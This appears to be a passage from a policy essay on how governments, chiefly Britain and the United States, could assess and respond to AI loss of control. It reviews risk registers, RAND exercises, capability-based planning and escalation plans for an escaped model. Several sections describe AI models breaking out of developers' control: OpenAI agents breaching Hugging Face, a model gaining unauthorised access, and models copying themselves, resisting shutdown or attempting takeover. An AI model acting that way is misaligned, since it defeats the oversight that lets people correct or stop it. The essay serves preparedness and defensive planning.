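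The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. A lead government department "owns" each risk, as the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains. That department assesses the risk and makes sure someone has planned for it.

For a pandemic, UK officials start with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event they find plausible after discarding highly unlikely extremes. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the current scenario, in which an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. Officials estimate the chance of this happening within five years. They also score its impact in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and combine the results. Panels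 that include outside experts challenge the scores.

The table shows part of the scales in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

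The pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Officials plot each risk's two scores on a grid, which helps them decide whether the risk needs its own plan. General plans for common consequences, such as mass casualties or power cuts, are enough for many risks.

Human extinction would be hard to represent on this grid. Officials might discard it at the start as an unlikely extreme. If they kept it, it would score 5 for impact, the same as an accident that killed 1,001 people. Each score on the deaths scale covers tolls about five times larger than the score below it. If the scale continued past 5, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11.

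### The reported cut-off

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) reports that the British assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. If so, the assessment would leave out many of the dangers that worry AI researchers.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an extract from the assessment's guidance that partly confirms this. The extract is undated but seems to come from an earlier edition. It requires a "credible possibility" that the event will occur within two years, which generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For deliberate attacks, officials can instead show that someone has the intent and capability to attack and that Britain is vulnerable. They keep excluded risks "under review".

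The two-year limit is out of date for many risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* and the 2025 and 2026 registers use two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. It is less clear whether the 1 in 100,000 floor still applies, because the 2025 register mentions a threshold for inclusion without giving a figure.

The probability floor alone would not exclude AI on most published estimates. Even the superforecasters' median, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is five times higher than the floor. The short assessment period and the demand for evidence are bigger obstacles. Under the older guidance, officials could set a risk aside if they had too little evidence to assess it, and extinction from AI fits that description.

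In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of the committee on risk planning criticised this way of working as biased against unlikely but very harmful events. The minister replied that the main focus was on the next five years. That is long enough to prepare for a flood, but perhaps not to train specialists, pass laws and negotiate with other countries over advanced AI.

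### Why AI became a "chronic" risk

The register covers "acute" risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a continuing problem that gradually damages the economy, national security or people's way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are in the same category. Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The government now assesses them separately because it thinks scores for likelihood and impact work less well for slow, connected problems.

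The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. Officials based it on existing research and workshops about possible futures, and gave no likelihood scores. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, job losses, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, and the possible use of AI to design biological weapons. It warns that progress may outpace safety measures and that countries may enter an arms race, but it does not mention loss of human control over AI.

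The chronic category suits gradual disempowerment and the years of accumulating damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario. It does not suit an AI system that escapes its developer and starts attacking computer networks. That would be a distinct event needing an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. The government already divides other subjects this way. For example, it treats climate change as a chronic risk and heatwaves and floods as acute ones. It could also list AI's slow effects in the document on chronic risks and a sudden loss of control in the one on acute risks.

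The guide accompanying the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. The register has 95 entries, and the new ones include a widespread digital failure and a cyberattack on water supplies. According to the guide, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen the acute risks they are responsible for.

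A new entry in the UK's National Risk Register covers a sophisticated attack on data centres. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government gives this scenario a 5–25% likelihood and expects at most 200 deaths. Planning for it would mean preparing for human attackers and a far smaller disaster than an AI catastrophe.

In February 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, the minister Dan Jarvis did not say yes or no. He replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis, 2026). In a separate answer the following week, Narayan (2026), a minister in that department, wrote that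 the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress with transformative impacts".

British officials have therefore considered loss of control. But a scenario in one department's register may get less scrutiny than one in the national assessment, which the government uses to plan for the most severe risks. Jarvis also did not disclose how likely or harmful the department thought the scenarios were, so the public could not use his answer to compare them with a pandemic.

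### How the influenza scenario misled planners

Adding a loss-of-control scenario to the national register would not guarantee good preparation. Before COVID-19, the government ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks to the country, but it based the scenario on influenza. Officials expected a plan for influenza to work for other airborne diseases too, because these diseases have a lot in common.

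Officials also expected a coronavirus to do much less harm. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the committee on risk planning, told the House of Lords (2023) that officials had advised that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. About 211,000 people had died by the time he spoke. On the register's scale, 100 deaths would score only 3 out of 5. Mengesha and colleagues add that the influenza plans failed to anticipate people spreading the disease without symptoms. Plans that rely on finding and isolating people who look ill work badly against such a disease.

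The government had planned for a pandemic, but for the wrong type. It has since broadened the pandemic scenario to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. It is also reviewing the whole assessment, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and will make changes from 2027.

A single AI scenario could mislead planners in the same way. If officials planned for a model that copies itself to rented computers abroad, they might prepare to trace the copies and ask cloud companies to disconnect them. Those plans would be of little use if the model stayed inside its developer's network and tampered with the training of its successor, or if hospitals and ministries depended on it so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off.

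The Lords committee's 2021 report urged the government to move from forecasting separate risks towards general preparedness, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*. The government agreed with the "spirit" of the report.

### RAND's comparison of six hazards

American researchers used a much longer period. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, federal agencies had to assess dangers over the next 30 years, and they asked RAND for help. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, compared AI with five other hazards. (This is Anu Narayanan of RAND, not Arvind Narayanan of Princeton.)

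| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Ways to improve response and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data or rigorous modelling | "Not applicable" |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy | Evacuation, a more resilient society |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Stocks of food and medicine, plans to keep government running |
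| Climate change | Below 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Expansion of existing measures |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics becoming more likely | Strong for natural ones, weak for laboratory accidents and attacks | Faster development of medical treatments |
| Supervolcano | Once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but incomplete records | Shared observations and warnings |

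Willis and colleagues found that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They expected the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall, and the danger from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI to grow. They were too uncertain about AI to say how much its danger would grow. They thought AI could worsen nuclear, biological and climate risks, destabilise governments and economies, and possibly disempower humanity.

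The minimum probability a government sets strongly affects which risks its assessment includes. A supervolcanic eruption, at about 1 in 15,000 a year, would meet the older British threshold, but the large asteroid impact, which could cause human extinction, would be 100 times too unlikely.

RAND's entry on response and recovery matters most for AI planning. Willis and colleagues considered the category "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were so uncertain, but they listed ways to prevent an AI catastrophe or stop it early, such as pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and retaining the ability to withdraw a system.

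RAND listed preparations for nuclear war even though estimates of its likelihood cover almost the entire range from 0 to 100%, so uncertainty about likelihood cannot be the whole reason for leaving out the response to an AI catastrophe. Planners have a fairly clear idea of what people would need after a nuclear war, but no such agreement about what they would need after an AI catastrophe. They can still prepare for several different possibilities.

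RAND advised governments to develop plans once they had adequate evidence about a risk, but also to adapt their planning to uncertainty that nobody can resolve. For AI, these recommendations are in tension, and the second is better because a government that waited for good evidence about how people lose control of AI might get it only from an event it could not reverse.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

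In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics to calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count and no theory good enough to predict it. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no good reason for governments to defer to it.

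Forecasters with strong records do not solve this problem, because ordinary scoring hardly tests their skill with very rare events. A common method, the Brier score, takes the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance, and a forecaster gives it 1%. The event will almost certainly not happen, and the penalty will be

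(0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001

Someone who answered 50% would get a penalty of 0.25. The forecaster's estimate is 10,000 times too high but barely affects the score. A forecaster who put a real 1% risk at one in a million would usually get a very small penalty too.

On the British grid, AI's likelihood score depends on whose estimate is used. If spread evenly over time, the superforecasters' estimate gives AI a 0.025% chance of causing human extinction in five years, which would score 1. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years implies just over 5% in five years, which would score 4, the same as a pandemic.

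One reply is that if officials use the grid to decide where to spend money, refusing to give AI a number and leaving it off may have much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Governments also rely on judgement for other risks. British officials score terrorist attacks by considering the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. But they have known groups and past attacks to study, so their judgements have more evidence behind them than any estimate of extinction.

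Rough estimates can also be enough for some decisions. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it removed only about 3% of the extinction risk that the superforecasters estimated. But a sceptic could answer that even the superforecasters' low estimate has no sound basis, and nobody knows how much risk the money would remove.

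Expert surveys can help even planners who distrust the probabilities altogether. Saeri and colleagues also asked which parts of society were most vulnerable to AI risks, and the experts named information, finance and national security. A government could use that answer to decide where to look for weaknesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates cannot support a precise ranking of AI against floods or terrorism, or justify a costly policy by themselves. Their argument still leaves room for government action, and they favour policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. To find such policies, planners need a method that does not start by ranking disasters by likelihood.

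### Capability-based planning

In capability-based planning, planners imagine many different emergencies, list what a government would need to be able to do in each, and give priority to the capabilities that matter in many of them. A capability can be a legal power, a trained team, or a working arrangement with companies. For example, if several scenarios involve a dangerous model running on rented computers, the government needs a way to find out who is renting them and cut off their access, regardless of which scenario is most likely.

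Armed forces and emergency agencies already work this way. The US Department of Homeland Security once drew up a list of target capabilities from 15 national scenarios. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards attacks. Britain runs an internal National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how ready the government is to respond to its worst-case scenarios. The 2026 assessment covered 23 capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team to challenge the findings.

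Mengesha and colleagues, who wrote their paper in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, propose using the same approach for AI. They tried it on four dangers: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar stories, they varied three features of each danger. For loss of control, these were whether few or many developers had the technology, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had already begun to improve itself. Three features with two options each give eight combinations.

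They listed 65 capabilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or restoring infrastructure. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated the capability's effectiveness and side effects on a three-point scale.

A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is relevant, at least partly effective, and free of severe side effects. If the power to shut down data centres would help in 12 of 28 scenarios but do severe and lasting damage in five of those 12, it would count in seven of the 28, or 25%. A government that cared only about ending the crisis could use a rule that gives more weight to effectiveness.

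### What the pilot found

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and nobody rated any of them more than twice. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable. Biological scenarios needed far fewer. If each of 12 indispensable capabilities had a 90% chance of working, and failures were independent, the chance that all of them worked would be

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

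A government could therefore prepare well in most respects and still probably fail. This is a reason to put more effort into preventing a loss of control than into responding to one.

The pilot also suggests that governments would find it hard to improvise a response. Mengesha and colleagues measured the gap between the capabilities each scenario required and those a government could produce without preparation. The gap was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Health and cybersecurity agencies already have some of the necessary staff and powers.

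Coordination ranked best under most rules. Getting institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries were useful in many scenarios and seldom did much harm. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

Nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in global catastrophes from which humanity might recover. The other four mattered only in existential scenarios, and all involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. If a larger study confirmed this, governments could use much of the same preparation for both kinds of disaster and add a short list of special powers for existential risk.

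These figures are too weak to support firm conclusions. Mengesha and colleagues chose the scenarios and supplied the ratings themselves, and only seven scenarios were existential. They also counted a capability as indispensable if other essential measures depended on it, so one chain of connected steps could add several capabilities to the total of 12. They describe their results as illustrative and estimate that a full study with several raters would require thousands of judgements.

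The method does not remove probability entirely either. If planners give every scenario equal weight, choosing which scenarios to include partly takes the place of assigning probabilities. The researchers compared their scenarios with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of these worlds, but only 14% fitted the one with slow AI progress. Someone who expects slow progress would therefore have less reason to pay for many of these capabilities.

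This matters less for cheap measures, such as naming a lead organisation for each kind of AI crisis, than for equipment or powers that cost billions or could disrupt the whole economy. For those, a government would still need a rough idea of how likely the danger was. The pilot also leaves open when officials should start building a capability and what should trigger its use.

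## What would an emergency plan for loss of control contain?

Considering a specific emergency makes it easier to say when officials should build a capability and what should trigger its use. Suppose a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, finds that an unidentified customer is running a very capable AI model that a leading developer has trained but not released. Nobody at the developer set it running there, and the developer cannot switch it off.

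| Stage | Who must act | Authority they need | What could delay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Cloud company, developer, anyone the model attacks | Permission to inspect a customer's activity and share the findings | The customer looks ordinary, and nobody knows whom to call |
| Verification | Developer and a government technical team | Power to demand records and preserve evidence | The developer fears blame, and the government lacks experts |
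| Decision | A named official, or a deputy | Emergency powers with an agreed trigger | Disputes over who is behind the incident |
| Containment | Cloud companies, then network and grid operators | Contract terms for one account, emergency law for anything wider | Computers abroad, unknown side effects |
| Recovery | Infrastructure operators and independent investigators | Power to keep systems off until they are safe | Pressure to reconnect |

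### Detection

In the closest real case, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim raised the alarm. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). An internal OpenAI team had noticed AI agents using a message board in late May, about eight weeks before the company disclosed the breach (Jackson and Ford, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings. In a separate case, Anthropic learned that one of its models had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher.

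A plan cannot rely on the developer to notice a loss of control first. A cloud company would need a legal right to examine suspicious activity and tell others about it, as well as a government contact who answers at any hour. The developer's employees would need a protected way to report what they had seen, as RAND recommended in 2025.

Existing reporting rules might not cover the escaped model. Booth notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach, because California and New York laws require reports only of incidents that risk far greater harm. In September, OpenAI still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, though it was working on one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

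### Verification

Most alarms about escaped models would be false. Suppose customers start a million large computing jobs a year, and one of them is an escaped model. A detector that catches 99% of escaped models and wrongly flags one harmless job in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Someone has to check each alarm before anyone disrupts more than one account.

The developer has to take part in the investigation, because outsiders have no copy of an unreleased model for comparison. OpenAI confirmed that a research model available only inside the company was the main cause of the Hugging Face breach. Yet Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility only when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. Investigators would also have to find out how many copies of the model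 were running. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack.

Officials would then need to know whether anyone was directing the model. A thief, a foreign intelligence service or an employee might have copied it, or it might have escaped by itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that show how much the response depends on the answer. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it.

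The players wanted an assertive response that would also deter a move against Taiwan if China was responsible, but China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. They could hardly do both, so they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Suspending the account and preserving the evidence would serve the same purpose in the case of the escaped model.

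The players also noted that most AI experts work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. A developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to answer slowly, so officials would need the power to make it hand over its records within hours.

### What should trigger an emergency?

RAND's earlier report found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that governments and companies do not share a definition of the problem or agree on its warning signs.

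In a 2025 playbook, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, proposed grading loss-of-control events by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The playbook puts the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, a figure adapted from an American threshold for cyberattacks of national importance.

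These grades could stop officials from "crying wolf" over minor faults, but a financial threshold would be a poor trigger for an emergency plan. When the cloud company finds the escaped model, the only loss may be an unpaid bill. By the time losses reached $1.4 billion, the model might have spread too far to stop. Stix and colleagues say it is an open question which deviations are signs of something worse.

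The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a five-level warning scale based partly on how widespread incidents are. A first escape would be an isolated incident, which belongs at Level 2, but strategic concealment by the model would indicate Level 4. Corrective measures no longer work at Level 5, so an emergency plan would have to start before then.

A better trigger would be something people can establish within hours, without first estimating the damage or agreeing on the model's motives. The plan could require a developer to notify the government as soon as it learned that a model above a stated capability threshold was running where the developer could not stop it. Evidence that the model was copying itself or resisting shutdown would then bring in the official who could order wider measures. If that official did not respond within an hour, a deputy would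 decide.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of containment. It starts from the definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is extremely costly, people need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If it is impossible, people can only make such cases less likely beforehand.

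An escaped model that can be stopped by suspending one account does not reach either category. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. An emergency plan would be most useful during that window.

A loss of control that people can still reverse may be an accident or may involve an adversary. In an accident, AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, without any of them trying to escape control. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these cases, which are automatic cut-offs that operators set up in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range.

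An AI system that works against people calls for deliberate escalation instead. Officials would authorise increasingly severe measures, with each step approved at a higher level of government, and keep them in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. The last column shows how they apply to the escaped model.

| Class | What people would shut down | Who would have to agree |
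|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individual systems, up to a single data centre | The cloud company and the developer |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, autonomous robots | Ministers, and other governments if the computers are abroad |
| 2 | Power and industrial production over wide areas | The head of government |

In the first hours, responders may not know whether the model is malfunctioning or working against them, and Gruetzemacher does not explain how to tell. A plan could make the smallest step automatic in either case. The cloud company would suspend the account once the alarm had passed a basic check, and would compensate the customer if the alarm was false. A person would have to decide on any larger step.

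RAND's players doubted that the US government could carry out the larger steps. They thought it had little ability to shut down robots, vehicles and utilities itself, and would depend on the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad. In one exercise, players pointed out that a rogue AI might already have compromised the telephone and internet networks they needed to coordinate the response.

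### False alarms and the harm from shutdowns

Shutting off power over a wide area could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Losing digital networks for days could break supply chains. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests that officials use a class of measures only when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would do. Officials would need very high confidence that the threat was real before using Class 2 measures, and they might not be able to get it quickly.

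Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, D the damage if nobody acts, s the share of that damage a shutdown would prevent, and C the cost of the shutdown. Acting at once is worth

p × s × D − C

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the alarm is real, the damage would be $100 billion, and an immediate shutdown would prevent half of it at a cost of $1 billion. Acting at once is then worth $1.5 billion on average. Waiting a day would settle whether the alarm was real, but a shutdown would by then prevent only a quarter of the damage. Since officials would pay for the shutdown only if they needed it, waiting is worth

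5% × ($25 billion − $1 billion) = $1.2 billion

Acting at once is slightly better. If the shutdown cost $2 billion, waiting would be better, since it would be worth $1.15 billion and acting at once $0.5 billion. Officials should therefore take cheap measures before verifying the alarm and expensive ones afterwards, unless waiting would leave almost no chance of success.

When extinction is possible, the same formula justifies drastic action on very little evidence. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, a power shutdown that cost $1 trillion and halved the danger would be worthwhile once the chance of extinction exceeded 1 in 40,000. A government that followed this rule would cause deadly blackouts in response to alarms that were nearly all false. After one or two blackouts, the public would probably not accept another, even if the next alarm was real.

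Players in RAND's exercises wanted estimates of the side effects before they ordered emergency measures. A government can commission those estimates in advance. It can also use food reserves and backup power to reduce the harm a shutdown would cause. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would then be more willing to order one in time.

### Recovery

Once people have contained the model, businesses and the public will want their services back. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials lift the restrictions before they have removed the threat, they will face the same emergency again. The developer would have an interest in declaring the danger over, so independent investigators should decide when it is. Services could return in a restricted mode while the investigators continued their checks, because every extra day of shutdown adds to the damage.

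The surest method would be to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to do either unless the harm had come close to an existential catastrophe.

A fast recovery can still be bad if it concentrates power or leaves people unable to change course later. A government that kept emergency control of the country's networks for years after stopping the AI system would weaken the self-government it was trying to protect. The plan should therefore specify when emergency powers expire. It should also specify who can stop the developer from training a successor before investigators find out how the first model escaped.

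### Agreeing on duties before a crisis

No single organisation controls the model, the rented computers and the networks that connect them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what organisations would have to do together if prevention failed. Unless these organisations agree beforehand when to notify one another and how to coordinate, they may first discuss these questions during the crisis.

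Companies are unlikely to close this gap by themselves. A company that keeps staff on standby or slows its work bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague commitments also give companies more room to bargain with regulators. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avert a shared climate disaster. When players did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed because even those who wanted to cooperate could not count on the others.

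Other fields have dealt with similar problems in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios, saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

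The authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts. In the case of the escaped model, the cloud company might plan to wipe the rented computers at once, while the developer might need them intact to find out whether there were other copies. The authority could spot that conflict by reading the plans, before an emergency.

Mengesha thinks that disclosing such plans could considerably improve coordination even without legal commitments. That may be true of the plans, but notification should be a legal duty because the developer that most needs to raise the alarm may also have the most to lose by doing so.

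### What companies have rehearsed

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios in October they thought a major event would happen within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and it does not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment.

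The planners examine worst cases, but Curi reports that they focus mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time and wanted to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. They assumed that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly, but would find that the economy depended too heavily on AI investment and that too many capable models were already free to download.

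Companies may rehearse containment separately, so this report does not show that they neglect it. But preparing Congress for the political aftermath would do little to stop the escaped model. A useful rehearsal would have to include the cloud companies and government officials who would need to act. Curi describes no such joint exercise.

### Would a plan help in the worst cases?

One objection is that a plan would fail when humanity's survival depended on it. In the second half of the RAND exercises, set a week after the attack, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. Companies are building ways to stop AI in an emergency, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know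 whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

An emergency plan could matter a great deal even if it wouldn't work against every system. It wouldn't help against a system that has already won, or that could win within minutes, but other cases can start out manageable and become impossible while people argue about what to do. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of containing an escaped model is 90% at first and halves every day. A response that takes one day would have a 45% chance of containing it, while one that takes four days would have a chance of about 6%.

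Gruetzemacher also thinks governments can make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible in some cases, for instance by keeping physical power-supply controls that only people can operate. The suggestion that credible plans might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover is more speculative, because such a system might just wait longer and prepare better. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway.

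### Plans that mainly reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that organisations had little ability to manage, including huge oil spills and nuclear war. He called these plans "fantasy documents" because their main effect was to persuade the public that someone was in control. Oil companies had a plan for a large spill off Alaska, but when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, they recovered only a small part of the oil. Clarke found that planners often made such plans look credible by comparing an unprecedented disaster to a familiar one. American officials, for example, compared evacuating cities before a nuclear war to evacuating them before a hurricane.

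Plans for loss of control could easily become documents of this kind. Stock exchanges and reactors are useful models for AI accidents, but neither has to deal with an opponent that studies its safety systems. A government might also use an emergency plan to justify letting companies build more dangerous models, which would leave people less safe than having no plan.

The RAND exercises had the opposite effect, since the players concluded that the United States lacked both a plan and the means to carry one out. Exercises can protect against Clarke's problem if they can reveal weaknesses. For the escaped model, an outside body could hold an unannounced drill at night and time how long the cloud company took to suspend the account, the developer to identify the model, and the responsible official to answer the phone. It could then publish the results, including the failures. The plan could also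 list the cases it could not handle.

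## Which national bodies would be responsible?

An official must be responsible for responding before a drill can time how long that official takes to answer the phone. The United States, Britain and China have each spread responsibility for existential risk from AI over several bodies. Some assess extreme risks, others test AI models or respond to disasters, and few can stop a company from building a dangerous system.

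### What the American Act requires

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act puts the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, an agency in the same department, in charge of assessing global catastrophic and existential risk. They must work with senior officials across the government, including the Treasury, the FBI, NASA and the armed forces. The assessment must estimate the risk over the next 30 years, forecast whether it will rise or fall significantly in the next ten, and recommend new laws where they would help. The U.S. Code requires a list that includes even very unlikely threats, whereas British officials can set a risk aside as too improbable.

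| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First assessment | 23 December 2023 |
| Later assessments | Every ten years, so the next by December 2033 |
| Annex to federal emergency plans | None |
| Exercise to test the annex | One year after the annex |
| Report to Congress | One year after the exercise |

Going by the date Pielke gives, the department published the first assessment about ten months late. Congress set no deadline for the annex, and the exercise and the report fall due only after the annex is written, so the department could leave all three undone without missing a deadline.

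A ten-year cycle is also slow for AI. The first assessment came out almost two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. By the time the next assessment is due, more than seven of the ten years covered by Evan Hubinger's estimate will have passed.

The annex is supposed to contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophic incident. Its planners must assume that several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments have been hit just as hard, and that the armed forces are too busy or too damaged to help much. Those assumptions are close to Quarantelli's definition of a catastrophe, and much harsher than the ones behind most hurricane plans. But the U.S. Code also requires planners to arrange relief from allied countries, which the same event might also have harmed.

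Congress ordered an assessment that includes the risk of extinction, but the plan it ordered is for helping survivors. The plan would be useful if an AI-driven cyberattack cut off power and water for weeks, but it would do nothing to prevent a loss of control. The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, so the Secretary could not use it to stop a company's project, even if the next assessment found that project intolerably dangerous.

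The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, an earlier version of the bill, would have set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. The final Act directs officials to coordinate but creates no such committee. A permanent one could at least have kept someone responsible for the subject between assessments.

### FEMA's limits

FEMA's main job is to coordinate other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) quotes a common saying among emergency managers that local officials carry out the response, states manage it and the federal government supports it. Most of FEMA's work follows a presidential declaration under the Stafford Act, the main American disaster law. The Act defines a major disaster as a natural disaster, or a fire, flood or explosion of any cause. An AI system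 spreading through computer networks might not qualify until it caused one of these.

The definition of a major disaster used to be wider. President Carter declared emergencies over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in 1978 and over the arrival of thousands of Cuban refugees by boat in 1980. Critics questioned whether disaster law was meant for such events, and federal auditors told Congress that this was unclear. Congress later narrowed the definition.

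This obstacle is smaller than it looks, because a president can ask FEMA to coordinate the response to almost anything. The agency deployed 11 times in 2022 and 2023 for incidents outside the Stafford Act. Staffing is a bigger problem. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that more than 4,300 people left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, about a sixth of its average workforce. The agency also rescinded its strategic plan that year. President Trump has suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form, and members of Congress have made proposals ranging from abolishing it to giving it a seat in the cabinet. FEMA is badly placed to plan decades ahead because it may not exist in three years.

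Another difficulty is that an agency that responds to real disasters, such as FEMA, will keep having to take staff away from exercises. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* lists exercises on a hurricane in 2018 and a Pacific Northwest earthquake in 2022. The one planned for 2020 was about cybersecurity, which is much closer to an AI emergency, but FEMA reasonably cancelled most of it because it needed the staff for COVID-19.

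### The federal AI standards centre

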